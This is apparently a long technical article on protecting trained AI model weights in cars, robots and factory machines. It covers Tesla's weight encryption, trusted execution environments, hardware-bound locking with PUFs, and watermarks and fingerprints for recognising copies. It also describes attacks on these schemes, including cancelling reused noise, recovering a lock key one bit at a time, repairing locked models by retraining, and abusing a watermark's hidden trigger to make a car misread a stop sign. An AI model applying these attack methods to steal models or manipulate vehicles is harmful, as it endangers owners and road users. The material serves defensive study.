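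Kühnapfel and colleagues do not say whether all cars get the same weight key. A shared key would let Tesla encrypt each version of the weights once and send every car the same file. Tesla would need to encrypt only the short weight key separately for each car. With individual weight keys, it would have to prepare a different file, perhaps of several gigabytes, for every car. But if a thief published a shared key, anyone who had downloaded the encrypted file could open it.

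Newer hardware will not solve this soon, at least in Tesla's cars. *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as writing on 22 November 2026 that "Cars will remain at AI4". The next chip, AI5, will go first into Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and into computers for training models, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw*. Tesla had also planned an intermediate chip for cars, AI4.5, but The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reports that the company has abandoned it, citing two people familiar with the decision.

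Tesla may have improved AI4 since the talk. A software update might move the weight key into a key slot, if the circuit allows it, but it could not change the start-up code fixed in chips already sold. Musk has publicised AI5's computing power, but much less is known about how well it resists fault injection. If Tesla sells Optimus, buyers will be able to open the robot and test AI5, as the Berlin team did with the car computer.

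### Running the whole model inside a TEE

Tesla could build secure memory into its neural processor because it designs its own chips. Most makers of robots and machines buy their chips and must use the trusted execution environment (TEE) that comes with them, usually on the main processor. The simplest approach is to run the whole model inside the TEE, which decrypts the weights in its own memory and returns only the output. Someone who controls the operating system can see the encrypted file and the outputs, but not the weights.

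Offline Model Guard, from universities in Nuremberg and Darmstadt, was an early system of this kind. Halfacree explains in *Offline Model Guard (OMG) Aims to Protect End Users, Vendors* that the device sets up the TEE, decides whether to decrypt the stored model, and then runs it, all offline. The researchers tested it on an Arm development board with a model that recognised spoken keywords. The protected model took 387 milliseconds and the unprotected one 379, a difference of about 2 percent, and both were 75 percent accurate.

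*Security for Distributed Machine Learning* (Gomez, Yu and Duverger, 2023) describes how the software company SAP used TEEs to protect a motion-detection model for security cameras, in a project with the French city of Antibes. SAP wanted to protect the camera data as well as the model, since either could leak from a device on a street.

A keyword model is tiny, though. Early versions of Intel SGX had 128 megabytes of protected memory, while a robot model with seven billion weights takes 3.5 gigabytes even at 4 bits, about 27 times as much. In tests for *Amulet* (2025), a transformer was too big to run entirely inside the test device's TEE. A large model also needs a graphics processor to run fast enough, and a TEE on the main processor normally cannot protect calculations on the graphics processor. Offline Model Guard lost little time partly because it did not have to give up a graphics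 processor.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) names Nvidia's confidential computing on its Hopper graphics processors and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture as two newer designs that can hold entire large models. Hopper is a data-centre product, so it can protect a model on a rented server but not in a car. Arm's architecture is a design for other companies' processors, so it could be used in robots and vehicles if the makers of their chips adopt it.

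Nvidia's Jetson Orin computers for robots support secure boot, disk encryption and OP-TEE, an open-source TEE that runs on the Arm processor. A robot company can use these to protect its stored model and keep the keys in the TEE. The model runs on the graphics processor, outside the TEE, so the company needs another way to protect it while it is in use.

### Splitting the model between the TEE and the graphics processor

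Many researchers have therefore tried to protect only part of the computation. One approach divides the model by layers. DarkneTZ, described in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, runs the sensitive layers in the TEE and the rest outside it. The owner has to choose the layers well. If a robot company adapted a public base model and changed all its layers a little, the layers outside the TEE would also contain some of the results of the company's private training.

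Other systems disguise the weights and let the graphics processor calculate with the disguised version. CoreGuard and TransLinkGuard, two 2024 systems in the same review, shuffle the rows or columns of the model's weight tables. Suppose a layer multiplies the inputs 2 and 10 by the weights 3 and 5 and adds the results, which gives 3 × 2 + 5 × 10 = 56. The company stores the weights in the order 5, 3. Someone who copies them and runs the model gets the wrong result, 5 × 2 + 3 × 10 = 40. The TEE stores the secret order and swaps the inputs to match, so the graphics processor gets 5 × 10 + 3 × 2 = 56.

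A thief can't try every possible order of 4,096 shuffled columns, because the number of orders has more than 12,000 digits. But if the model started from a public one and training changed it only slightly, the thief may be able to recover the order by matching each shuffled column to the public column it most resembles. Robot makers that build on free models are the most exposed to this attack.

In another method, the TEE hides a layer's inputs by adding a secret random number, or noise, to each one. The graphics processor multiplies the noisy inputs by the weights, and the TEE subtracts the noise's contribution from the result. Calculating that contribution requires multiplying the noise by the weights. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this takes about 16.8 million multiplications, as many as the layer itself. Repeating the calculation each time would save the TEE no work,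 so designers prepare some noise and its contribution in advance and reuse them.

Reusing noise exposes the information it was meant to hide. Suppose the hidden inputs are 3 and then 5, and the TEE adds the same noise, 7, to both. The attacker sees 10 and 12, and subtracting them cancels the noise and leaves 2, the true difference between the inputs. Real systems mix in noise in more complicated ways, but an attacker can still cancel it by combining enough queries. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* describes such an attack, which does not depend on lucky guesses, and argues that reusing noise for speed is a fundamental flaw in this type of design.

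*MirageNet* (2026), another split design, assumes, as Kerckhoffs recommended, that the attacker knows how the protection works. The attacker also has the public base model, can see every weight outside the TEE, and may first try to undo the disguise and then use what they have learned to train an imitation. The design keeps as little as possible in the TEE because every transfer into it takes time. In its experiments, *MirageNet* assumes that the TEE is perfectly secure. The Berlin team's attack is a reason to doubt that assumption for a machine in a customer's hands, because the processor they disrupted protected the rest of the chip.

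Splitting also slows the model down, because moving data in and out of the TEE takes time. *Amulet* runs the calculation on the graphics processor with disguised weights, without loading the model into the TEE. It takes 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model, but was 1.5 to 3 times faster than the existing split systems in the test, so those systems would take roughly 4 to 14 times as long as an unprotected model.

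### Deadlines

Whether a machine can tolerate this slowdown depends on how much time it has to spare. The table applies *Amulet*'s slowdown to three deadlines. The last two columns show how fast the unprotected model must run for the protected version to meet each deadline. These figures are rough because the slowdown on a robot's or car's computer could differ from the one in the test.

| Machine | Time available | Limit for the unprotected model at 2.8 times | Limit at 4.8 times |
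|---|---|---|---|
| Robot making one movement every 50 ms | 50 ms per movement | 18 ms | 10 ms |
| Car running its model ten times a second | 100 ms per run | 36 ms | 21 ms |
| Vial-inspection machine | 500 ms per set of pictures | 179 ms | 104 ms |

The fastest robot model that Xu and colleagues timed needs 2.6 milliseconds per movement and would easily stay within the limit. Nine of their 19 set-ups were too slow even without protection. The vial machine has the most time, but it must also take and process the pictures within its 500 milliseconds.

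Tesla's approach should add much less delay while driving. The car appears to decrypt the weights when it loads them, and the neural processor can then use them at full speed. At an assumed rate of one gigabyte a second, decrypting a 3.5-gigabyte model would add 3.5 seconds at start-up and nothing to each decision. A company that can get a chip with secure memory for its neural processor therefore avoids most of the trade-off between secrecy and speed. Most robot makers couldn't afford to design such a chip, so they depend on what Nvidia and other chip makers build.

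### Safety and old controllers

A car or robot must also meet functional safety requirements, which aim to keep faults in electronics from injuring people. If a protected model usually responds in 60 milliseconds but occasionally takes 300 because the TEE is busy, designers have to plan for a 300-millisecond delay rather than the average.

Encryption also adds new ways to fail. A damaged key makes an intact model unusable. If the model doesn't load when the car starts, the car can refuse to switch on automated driving. A restart on the motorway is more dangerous, and the car needs some other way to stop safely. Tesla's HW4 board has two Tesla chips, and a second chip with its own copy of the weight key could help if the first lost its copy. Secure memory can also hide faults from the maker's own technicians, who cannot read the weights to see whether a memory error has changed one. The chip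 has to run that check itself and report the result.

A factory controller installed 15 years ago may have no TEE, no secure boot and nowhere safe to keep a key. Replacing it can mean stopping the line and retesting the whole machine. The builder can instead leave it in place and run the model on a small new computer with protected hardware beside it. In the vial machine, the old controller would receive only "accept" or "reject" and would not need to handle the weights.

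A Tesla fetches the key to its weights from a server. A machine that is never online cannot do this, but the same kind of encryption works without a network. Before delivery, the builder records the public key that matches the new computer's private key. The builder can later encrypt each update so that only that computer can decrypt it, and send a technician with the file on a memory stick. If the technician loses the stick, whoever finds it cannot read the weights.

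## Tying a model to one machine

Binding a model means preparing it so that it works on the authorised machine but fails, or works badly, on any other, even an exact clone. Binding is meant to stop pirates who clone a whole production machine.

Encryption alone does not stop a pirate from running a model on a cloned machine that holds the right key, because the pirate doesn't need to read the model to run it. A model bound to one machine can be useless on another even if most of its weights are readable.

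Binding also differs from a licence check, in which a program looks for a valid licence and then runs an ordinary model. Alam and Mukhopadhyay (2020) point out in *Deep-Lock* that there are well-known ways to bypass such checks, and that the unlocked model then sits in memory. A pirate who removes the check gets an intact model. With binding, the model's calculations go wrong unless the machine supplies the right numbers, so removing a check doesn't help.

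Tesla's cars already use a form of binding, because each car saves the weight key in a form that only its own chip can decrypt. Ordinary industrial computers may not have such a chip, so researchers have looked for something unique in the hardware these computers already contain.

### A fingerprint from the hardware

When a memory chip receives power, each of its cells settles at 0 or 1. Tiny manufacturing differences bias many cells toward one value, so each chip has its own pattern that stays largely the same every time. This behavior is one kind of physically unclonable function (PUF). Other kinds take an input, called a challenge, and return a response. For example, the challenge can be a list of memory addresses to put under stress, and the response is the resulting errors. The machine can reproduce the response when it needs it, so it does not have to store a key.

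Li and Merchant (2026), in *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI*, reviewed 37 PUFs that need only software and could therefore be added to machines already in use. The responses from these PUFs contain errors. With one design, which overclocks a graphics processor, two readings from the same processor differ in about 10 percent of their bits on average, compared with about 56 percent for readings from different processors. If the errors were independent, a 32-bit response would be entirely correct only about 3.5 percent of the time. Many designs therefore store extra data for correcting these errors, but few studies have measured how much a thief could learn from it.

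Some memory PUFs take minutes to respond, while the fastest that works on ordinary memory while the machine is running takes 3 to 90 milliseconds. The start-up pattern is quick to read but is normally available only when the machine boots. Li and Merchant add that makers of small AI computers often lock the low-level software a PUF would need to control.

### The Hagenberg method

The Software Competence Center Hagenberg, an Austrian research centre, developed a binding method for production machines. Dorfmeister and colleagues choose some of a model's weights at random and pick a random challenge for each. They combine each weight with the PUF's response by XOR, an operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If the weight is 01101010 and the response is 11001100, the machine stores 10100110. When it loads the model, it sends the same challenge and applies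 XOR again, which restores the original weight. A clone gets a different response and so a different weight:

| | Authorised machine | Clone |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weight | 10100110 | 10100110 |
| PUF response | 11001100 | 01011001 |
| Weight after XOR | 01101010 | 11111111 |

Read as ordinary whole numbers, the clone calculates with 255 instead of 106.

An encrypted weight would reveal nothing about the original if every response were truly random, the same length as the weight and never reused. Dorfmeister and colleagues concede that real PUFs do not meet these conditions, because their responses are usually too short and different challenges can produce the same response.

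Dorfmeister and colleagues tried the method on four small models, which recognised handwritten digits, items of clothing, eight spoken commands, and whether a film review was positive or negative. In each model they encrypted 5 to 40 percent of the weights in one layer, using ten random selections. Accuracy fell markedly at 5 percent. The film-review model did no better than guessing once 10 to 20 percent were encrypted, and they judge that encrypting about 20 percent is enough. Running the decryption on a clone can give the thief a worse model than leaving the weights encrypted, because the clone's wrong responses scramble them a second time.

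The encrypted model is no larger than the original, but the machine also needs a list of the encrypted weights and their challenges. This helper data takes 12 bytes per encrypted weight. For the digit model at 20 percent, the paper gives a size of about 2.3 MiB (a MiB is 1,048,576 bytes), but its own figures lead to about 0.23 MiB, because 20 percent of the layer's 100,352 weights is 20,070, at 12 bytes each. Either amount is small, but the list grows with the model. Encrypting 20 percent of a robot model with seven billion weights would require a list of 16.8 gigabytes, nearly five times the size of the model itself at 4 bits per weight. Dorfmeister and colleagues say that a more efficient way of identifying the weights would shrink the list.

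### What the Hagenberg tests leave out

Dorfmeister and colleagues simulated a PUF in software, so their tests had no noise from real hardware, and they did not measure speed. One early memory PUF in Li and Merchant's review took two minutes to produce 4,080 bits, enough for 127 weights of 32 bits each. At that rate, reading the responses for 20,070 weights would take more than five hours every time the machine loaded the model.

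The attacker in the study has a copy of the model, perhaps from a backup or an update, but cannot query the PUF or watch the program run. Someone who holds the device may be able to do both. The prototype decrypts all the weights on loading and leaves them in main memory, where anyone who controls the operating system can look for them. According to Li and Merchant, that person may also be able to query the PUF repeatedly and replay its responses elsewhere. The method therefore protects much better against someone who has only the files than against someone who has had an original machine to study, as a pirate who has rebuilt the hardware probably has.

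SCCH's own summary of the project, *Hardware-Dependent Encryption for AI Models* (2024), describes a more developed version, with a prototype built with partner companies. This version encrypts the most influential parts of the model instead of random ones and decrypts them only while the model runs. SCCH also considered a block cipher in counter mode, a standard kind of encryption that expands one short key into as many key bits as the weights need. A machine using it would need only a single PUF response at start-up, which would remove most of the waiting. The summary gives no measurements of speed or accuracy.

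### Other ways to lock a model

Deep-Lock encrypts every weight in a model. It derives a separate key for each weight from one master key, combines the weight with its key using XOR, and replaces the result using a substitution table from AES, a widely used cipher. The software decrypts the weights again for every query, so it never leaves the unlocked model in memory. With a wrong key, the three image models that Alam and Mukhopadhyay tested did no better than guessing. The master key is stored in a separate security chip, which they assume nobody can read. Deep-Lock therefore ties a model to one machine only if each machine's chip holds a different master key.

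This decryption takes time. In *Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that Deep-Lock doubled the storage for an image-recognition network and raised the time to process 1,000 images from 0.76 to 1.80 seconds. Their method, EdgePro, took 0.90 seconds. It sets 5 percent of the artificial neurons in each layer to secret fixed values, the "passwords", and multiplies each layer's output by a secret factor. Training uses correct labels when the passwords are in place and wrong labels when they are not. On a task with ten possible answers, the trained network was 87.10 percent accurate with the passwords and 11.71 percent accurate without them.

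The passwords need protecting too. In a small digit-recognition network with one password neuron, an attacker who knew the scaling factors took from 16 seconds to 28 minutes to find a working substitute. With two password neurons, the search took more than 13 hours or ran out of time. The passwords are also the same on every machine unless the builder trains a separate version for each.

*Older and Wiser* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes using wear in a chip, normally a defect, as the key to a model. The method runs randomly chosen memory cells at a high voltage, which ages them within days and weakens their signal, then adjusts the model's weights so that it is accurate only with that pattern of weak cells. In simulations, accuracy on chips without the pattern fell to about 10 percent, no better than guessing among ten categories, while ten years of normal ageing lowered accuracy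 on the authorised chip by no more than one percentage point. The method works only on chips that do the arithmetic inside the memory itself, and Lin and colleagues assume that the thief has no training data.

DeepAttest works in the opposite direction, by controlling which models a device will accept. In *Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Systems via Hardware/Software Co-design*, Chen, Fu and colleagues put a device-specific pattern into some of the model's weights. A TEE checks for the pattern and stops any model that lacks it. This slowed two image networks by only 0.7 and 1.9 percent. DeepAttest would help the builder of the vial-inspection machine keep out a more lenient model, but would not stop a thief from running the builder's model on a computer without this check.

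*LLA* (2025) moves more of the lock into the AI chip by adding small circuits that shuffle a generative model's intermediate values according to a key, and it adjusts the model's weights to match. *Authority Backdoor* (2025) requires no changes to the chip and instead trains the model to work only when its input carries a pattern derived from the device's PUF. Someone who can record the model's inputs on the right device might be able to copy that pattern.

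The company Taalas goes furthest. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), it builds the weights permanently into a chip's transistors, so each chip runs one model and there is no file to copy. This could suit a machine that does the same job for years, but every new version of the model would need a new chip. This design also ties the model only to the chip, so a pirate could still move the chip to another machine.

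### Retraining a locked model

The Hagenberg centre names fine-tuning attacks on partly encrypted models as a major threat. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further, which a thief can do with some examples of their own to repair the damaged copy. The Hagenberg tests changed only one layer, and at most 40 percent of the weights in it. The helper data also lists exactly which weights are wrong, so a thief could set those to zero and retrain only them. If the model started from a public one, the thief can replace the wrong weights with the public ones, much as the attacker in *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) does with models only partly inside a TEE.

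Several groups have tested such repairs on the same collection of clothing pictures. It has ten categories, so guessing gives 10 percent.

| What the lock changed | Accuracy after retraining | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All layers of a simple network | 59.17% | Pan and colleagues |
| All layers of a convolutional network | 80.06% | Pan and colleagues |
| The chip's calculations, depending on a key (HPNN) | 82.43% | Alam and Mukhopadhyay |
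| A small number of weights | 51.14% | *AdvParams* |
| Every weight (Deep-Lock) | About 10% | Alam and Mukhopadhyay |

The figures for encrypted layers come from *Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection* (Pan, Dong and colleagues, 2022), whose method also uses a PUF. In its tests, encrypting more layers made a model harder to repair. The attacker had up to 10 percent of the original training data, as in the HPNN and Deep-Lock tests. *AdvParams* (2021) resisted retraining fairly well although it altered few weights, and a traffic-sign model locked the same way recovered to only 61.66 percent. The number of weights a lock changes is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists retraining.

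These percentages are hard to judge without knowing how well the thief could have done by training a new model on the same examples. Someone with a tenth of the clothing pictures could discard the Deep-Lock weights, train from scratch, and surely do better than 10 percent. The Deep-Lock result therefore means that the stolen weights are worthless, but the thief can still train a model without them. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) made this comparison for a language model and found that repairing the locked copy worked about as well as fine-tuning from the ordinary starting point. In the same study's tests on two image models, about five passes through the training data restored most of the accuracy at one lock setting, but retraining did not fully restore it at two others.

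How well this protects a factory's model depends largely on whether rivals have the data to repair a stolen copy. A rival with its own vial line has plenty of pictures of good vials and could use them to repair a stolen inspection model. A rival that stole a welding model would need records of skilled operators' settings, and a company with those records could train its own model.

### Finding the key one bit at a time

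Sometimes a thief can recover the key without retraining the model. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (Basak, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack on a lock that arranges a layer's 512 columns of weights in 256 pairs. Each bit of the PUF's key determines whether the two columns in a pair swap places. The 2²⁵⁶ possible keys are far too many to try, but a partly correct key gives a partly working model, so an attacker can work out the key one bit at a time. Basak and colleagues tried both values of each bit, measured the model's accuracy on 5,000 labelled pictures of digits and kept the better value. One pass through all 256 bits needs about 512 tests.

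After about seven minutes, the attackers had recovered 85 percent of the key bits and raised the model's accuracy from 58 to 93.5 percent, compared with 96.5 percent before locking. A new network trained on the same 5,000 pictures reached only 59 percent, so in this case the stolen weights were worth having. The attackers never touched the PUF. Their task was easier because they used one key for all three layers and the network was tiny, with weights of only +1 or −1. With a good ordinary cipher, a partly correct key would be useless, because even one wrong bit produces nonsense throughout.

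### What industrial suppliers sell

Most commercial protection products for machine builders rely on a stored key or a licence. The key is often kept in a dongle, a small security device that plugs into the computer.

Wibu-Systems, a German licensing company, sells software that encrypts both a program and its model file. Its *AI, Machine Learning, and Python* gives the example of a medical device that predicts Parkinson's disease. The maker builds a chip that stores keys permanently into the device so that nobody can unplug it. The program can read the model only if the chip holds the right key. For cheaper products with lower security needs, the company offers a licence file tied to the computer. CODESYS, which makes software for industrial controllers, explains that this file relies on a combination of the machine's characteristics. A pirate who rebuilds the same hardware may manage to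 imitate some of them. Attacks on the computer's memory may work even with the chip.

Thales, another supplier, combines encryption with limits on use. Dondl and Zunke, in *AI Security*, suggest that a licence could cap the number of classifications in a given period, to stop a competitor from using the model to label its own pictures. Like any query limit, this cap is weakened by the need to allow for a production line running at full speed.

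Beckhoff, a German maker of industrial control computers, lets builders encrypt and sign their control programs and tie them to a Beckhoff computer or dongle. But according to Beckhoff's *TwinCAT 3* (2022), these functions covered only the conventional control program (the PLC area). For trained models, Beckhoff's *Conversion from ONNX to XML and BML* recommends delivering a binary file because it loads faster and its contents are "no longer simply viewable". The company provides no way to convert the file back, but the format is not encryption, so anyone who works it out can read the weights. A builder who relied on the dongle could protect the control program but leave the model easy to copy.

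MVTec sells HALCON, software for industrial image inspection. Its *serialize_dl_model* function packs a trained model for storage, and *encrypt_serialized_item* encrypts the package with a password. This keeps the stored model secret but does not tie it to one machine, because the password works on any computer. To tie the model to one machine, the builder has to link the password to something that only that machine has.

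### Repairs and bankruptcies

If a PUF uses a machine's memory, replacing a faulty memory board also replaces the fingerprint, so a technician can no longer just fit a spare. Dorfmeister and colleagues recommend decrypting the model before the repair and encrypting it again for the new part. If the old part has already failed, somebody has to encrypt the original model for the new hardware and install it. The production line may stand still until the builder responds.

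A dongle avoids this problem. Beckhoff's *Working with TwinCAT 3 license dongles* explains that a plant can replace the control computer without licensing the new one, because the licence is on the dongle. But a pirate can also steal the dongle and plug it into a clone. A builder could instead encrypt the model with a random key and store two encrypted copies of that key, one tied to the memory and one to the processor. The machine could then still run the model after losing either part, but a thief would need to defeat only one of them.

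Bankruptcy is harder to plan for, because a production machine can outlive its builder. With the Hagenberg method, the machine would run until the part behind the PUF failed, and by then the original model might be lost. With Beckhoff's system, a builder needs a certificate to create licences, but customers don't need it to use them. Existing machines would keep running, but if the computer a licence was tied to broke, the plant could not get a new licence. Beckhoff says it cannot restore the certificate's password if the builder loses it. A Wibu-Systems licence can be permanent or a subscription, and a subscription may end when nobody is left to renew it.

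A buyer can ask the builder to deposit the unencrypted model, and whatever is needed to install it, with an independent party that releases them if the builder goes out of business. The deposit is one more copy that could leak, but without it the buyer might have to scrap an otherwise working machine because of one broken board.

### Models that fail quietly

Dorfmeister and colleagues make a copied model inaccurate instead of unusable. A thief may then overlook the protection, and the authorised machine has fewer weights to decrypt. They suggest limiting the loss of accuracy to a few percentage points, so that a thief cannot easily tell why the model does badly. They have not tested whether this works.

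In one of their examples, a model running on a clone confuses cats and dogs, which harms nobody. In another, a model controls the path of an industrial robot arm. If the cloned arm sometimes misses its path, it endangers the people working beside it, who may not know it is a clone. A degraded welding model might set 100 amperes where the sheet needs 120, and the weak weld could pass inspection and break later.

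The authorised machine can suffer the same fault. If its memory ages, the factory is unusually hot or a technician swaps a board, the PUF may give some wrong responses, and the paying customer gets a slightly damaged model without warning. Li and Merchant want researchers to test software PUFs systematically across different devices, operating conditions and ageing stages.

In a safer design, the machine does not start if the decrypted model is wrong. The builder can store a checksum, a short number calculated from all the correct weights, and have the machine check the decrypted model against it before anything moves. A pirate could remove this check, like a licence check, but would gain nothing because the weights would still be wrong. A suitable checksum would not help a search like that of Basak and colleagues either, because it shows only whether the whole model is correct. However,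 a machine that fails to start shows the thief that the model is protected.

If the machine decrypts weights during operation, as in the newer Hagenberg version, it has to check every decryption rather than only checking at start-up, because a wrong response could spoil a single decision hours after start-up. It also has to be able to stop safely in the middle of a movement. Limits on speed, force or welding current that do not depend on the model would protect the people nearby whatever the cause of the error.

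## Marking a model so that a copy can be recognised

If someone copies a model despite encryption and binding, its owner may want to prove that a competitor's machine contains the copy. Comparing the files rarely helps, because a little extra training changes the weights. The owner needs a feature that survives such changes and that an unrelated model would not have. This can be a feature added to the model (a watermark) or one it already had (a fingerprint).

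Neither prevents copying. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes both as ways to identify a pirated model after the infringement. The owner must first find a suspicious machine and then get the chance to test it. If a competitor runs the copy only inside its own plant, the owner may never find out.

The owner can put a watermark into the weights. They choose some weights and a secret multiplier for each, then add a term to the training formula that pushes the sum of the multiplied weights above or below zero. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 and multipliers of 1, −1 and 1, the sum is 0.1. A positive sum stands for a 1 and a negative sum for a 0, so a series of sums can encode a message. To read it, the owner needs the weights of the suspected copy, which a competitor is unlikely to hand over.

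To make a fingerprint, the owner collects inputs close to the point where the model changes its answer, such as pictures of vials that it only just accepts. A copy will usually give the same answers on these inputs, while a separately trained model will give different answers on many of them. Fingerprinting works even for models already in customers' machines, whereas a watermark has to be added before delivery.

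### A secret drawing

NXP, which makes chips for cars and industrial equipment, launched a watermarking tool in January 2023. Sowery (2023) reports in *NXP protects machine learning IP with eIQ Model Watermarking* that the tool lets developers prove copying without access to the suspect model's code.

NXP's *eIQ Watermarking Extension* describes how to mark a model with a secret drawing. The owner makes the drawing and picks two of the model's categories. The tool lays the drawing faintly over some training pictures from the first category and labels them as the second. In NXP's example, the model classifies an ace as a jack when a faint drawing of a cow covers the card. The tool also adds correctly labelled pictures of aces with other drawings and of other cards with the cow, so that the model learns to make this mistake only when the cow is on an ace. To test a suspect machine, the owner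 shows it pictures with the drawing, through its camera if necessary, and checks whether it makes the same mistake.

The tool works with models that sort pictures or find objects in them, so it could suit a detector like Audi's, but not the vial model, which has no categories. NXP's *eIQ® Model Watermarking Technology* lists the chips the tool supports, including one for machine vision and industrial devices and another for safety-related products. Since the mark comes from the training pictures, a copy should still carry it when run on another company's chip.

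NXP says that the mark doesn't reduce accuracy or speed, although its troubleshooting advice allows for a very minor loss. It also says that the mark survives when a thief trains an imitation on the model's answers, but the guide gives no figures for this or for how reliably the test recognises a copy. Survival is uncertain because a thief who doesn't know the drawing has no reason to include it in the queries, so the imitation could pick up the reaction only indirectly. Joshi, in *NXP Offers Watermarks for AI Models*, welcomes the tool but cautions that "watermarking won't stop theft".

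The hidden reaction also stays in every machine the owner sells. If a carmaker chose "stop" and "speed limit" as the two categories, anyone who learned the drawing could put it on a stop sign as an adversarial example and make the car misread the sign. A factory can avoid this by choosing two kinds of defect that both lead to rejection, so that the drawing never gets a bad part accepted.

### How many matches count as proof

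An unrelated model will sometimes give the expected wrong answer by chance, so the owner has to decide before the test how many matches count as proof. Suppose that unrelated models mistake a picture with the drawing for the second category 10 percent of the time, and that a copy still does so 60 percent of the time after the thief has retrained it. If each picture is an independent trial, the chances are as follows:

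| Pictures shown | Matches required | Chance of accusing an unrelated model | Chance of recognising the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.86% | 68% |
| 20 | 7 | 0.24% | 99% |
| 20 | 10 | 0.0007% | 87% |

Showing more pictures can improve both figures. With the number of pictures fixed, requiring more matches protects innocent companies but lets more copies through.

Even a false-accusation rate of 0.24 percent can mislead an owner who tests many machines. Suppose 5 machines out of 1,000 contain a copy. The test will probably flag all 5, along with two or three of the other 995, so about a third of the flagged machines will not contain a copy.

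The pictures are also not independent, because they all contain the same drawing. An unrelated model that misclassifies the drawing as a scratch may do so in all 20 pictures, and testing it on another 100 would not correct the mistake. The owner can find out how often this happens only by running the test on many unrelated models, preferably ones trained for the same job.

### Why robots are harder to test

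A robot model outputs movements, and two good models may move a robot in nearly the same way. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a fingerprint based on how closely a model's responses match those of the protected model. On a scale where the protected model scores 1, a retrained copy scored 0.9989 and a model without the mark scored 0.9979, a difference too small to support an accusation.

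The owner may also see only the part of the output that reaches the motors, after the controller has capped, smoothed or delayed it. A test that compares each command with an expected value can fail if the commands are delayed by even one step. Whoever took the model has probably also retrained it for a different arm, gripper or set of tasks.

An owner who can't get near the robot may have to rely on video. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* describes CoNoCo, a mark for this case. Many robot models that learned by trial and error add a little random noise to every command. CoNoCo replaces it with noise calculated from a secret key and concentrated in a secret range of frequencies. The tester recreates this noise and measures how strongly it is related to the filmed movement at those frequencies. In the idealised case, the square of this measure is S/(S + 1), where S is the strength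 of the mark divided by the strength of everything else at that frequency. If the two are equally strong, the result is 0.5, and if the mark is a ninth as strong, it is 0.1. The robot's weight and motors change the movement, but they don't change this result as long as their effect is linear and constant.

In simulation, CoNoCo distinguished marked robots from unmarked ones almost perfectly, even from video. It also worked on a real wheeled robot that cameras tracked for 50 seconds at a time. A simpler mark made of pure tones was as easy to detect, but testers with the wrong key detected it too, so it could not identify the owner. CoNoCo needs a clear view of the robot and a model that adds random noise to its commands.

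Liu and colleagues argue that a mark in a fixed range of frequencies is too easy to remove. They added tones between 1 and 2 Hz to a robot's commands and then filtered out that range. Filtering cut the share of single runs in which they could detect the mark from 82 to 17 percent for one model and from 95 to 18 percent for another. In the CoNoCo team's earlier tests, attacks on its own secret frequency range either barely affected detection or made the robot perform worse. Tones are easier to spot in a recording than CoNoCo's noise, so the filter test may overstate how vulnerable CoNoCo is.

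### A mark in the model's random numbers

Liu and colleagues put their own mark at the start of the calculation, where a filter cannot easily find it. In models such as π0.5, the noisy draft behind each short series of movements is a list of random numbers, called the seed. A world-action model also starts from a seed, but first predicts how the scene will change and then works out which movements would produce that change. The method works as follows:

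1. For each task, the software uses a secret key to choose up to five series of movements to mark.
2. For these, it mixes the ordinary seed z with secret numbers r calculated from the key. The new seed is √(1 − β²) × z + β × r, where β sets the strength of the mark. Its variance, a measure of spread, stays the same because (1 − β²) + β² = 1. The experiments used β = 1, which means that the secret numbers replaced the ordinary ones entirely.
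3. To test a suspect robot, the owner has it carry out tasks and records the commands that reach its motors. The owner also needs the camera images and instructions that the robot received.
4. A computer searches for the seed that would make the owner's own model produce those commands. It fits only the recorded ones and does not have to guess the rest.
5. The software multiplies each number in the recovered seed by the matching secret number and adds up the results. It does the same with 32 wrong keys to see what scores occur by chance.

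Suppose the recovered seed is 0.8, −1.1, 0.2 and −0.6. The right key, with secret numbers 1, −1, 0.5 and −0.5, gives a score of 0.8 + 1.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 2.3. A wrong key with the numbers −0.5, −1, 1 and 0.5 gives −0.4 + 1.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.6. If the scores for wrong keys average 0.1 and typically vary by 1.1, the right key's score is above that average by twice the typical variation.

A score of 2 from one run is weak evidence, but the owner can repeat the test. Over 16 runs, the right key's total grows to 32, while the chance variation grows only with the square root of the number of runs, to 4. The total is then 8 times the chance variation. In the single-arm test with π0.5, the right key's total over 16 runs averaged 38.6, and only about one wrong key in 1,000 reached 11.8.

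Liu and colleagues tested π0.5 and the world-action model LingBot-VA in simulation on two sets of tasks, LIBERO-10 for one robot arm and RoboTwin for two. They also checked whether the test could pick the right key from 33, which matters if the owner gives each customer a different key to find out who leaked the model.

| Model and robot | Task success without the mark | Task success with the mark | Right key picked after 1 run | Right key picked after 16 runs |
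|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA, one arm | 94% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| LingBot-VA, two arms | 57% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| π0.5, one arm | 96% | 96% | 44% | 100% |
| π0.5, two arms | 50% | 57% | 23% | 100% |

Checking only whether a model carries the mark is simpler, and 16 runs were enough to detect it every time with the threshold set so that 1 percent of wrong keys would pass. The pass rate for unmarked robots could differ from that 1 percent, and was 2.4 percent for LingBot-VA with two arms.

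The mark survived moderate fine-tuning in all four combinations. When 30 percent of the weights were removed from the part of π0.5 that produces movements, detection in the two-arm test fell to 56 percent after 16 runs but returned to 100 percent after 64. A delay of one step cut detection in the single-arm π0.5 test to 28 percent, but it returned to 100 percent when the software tried different time shifts.

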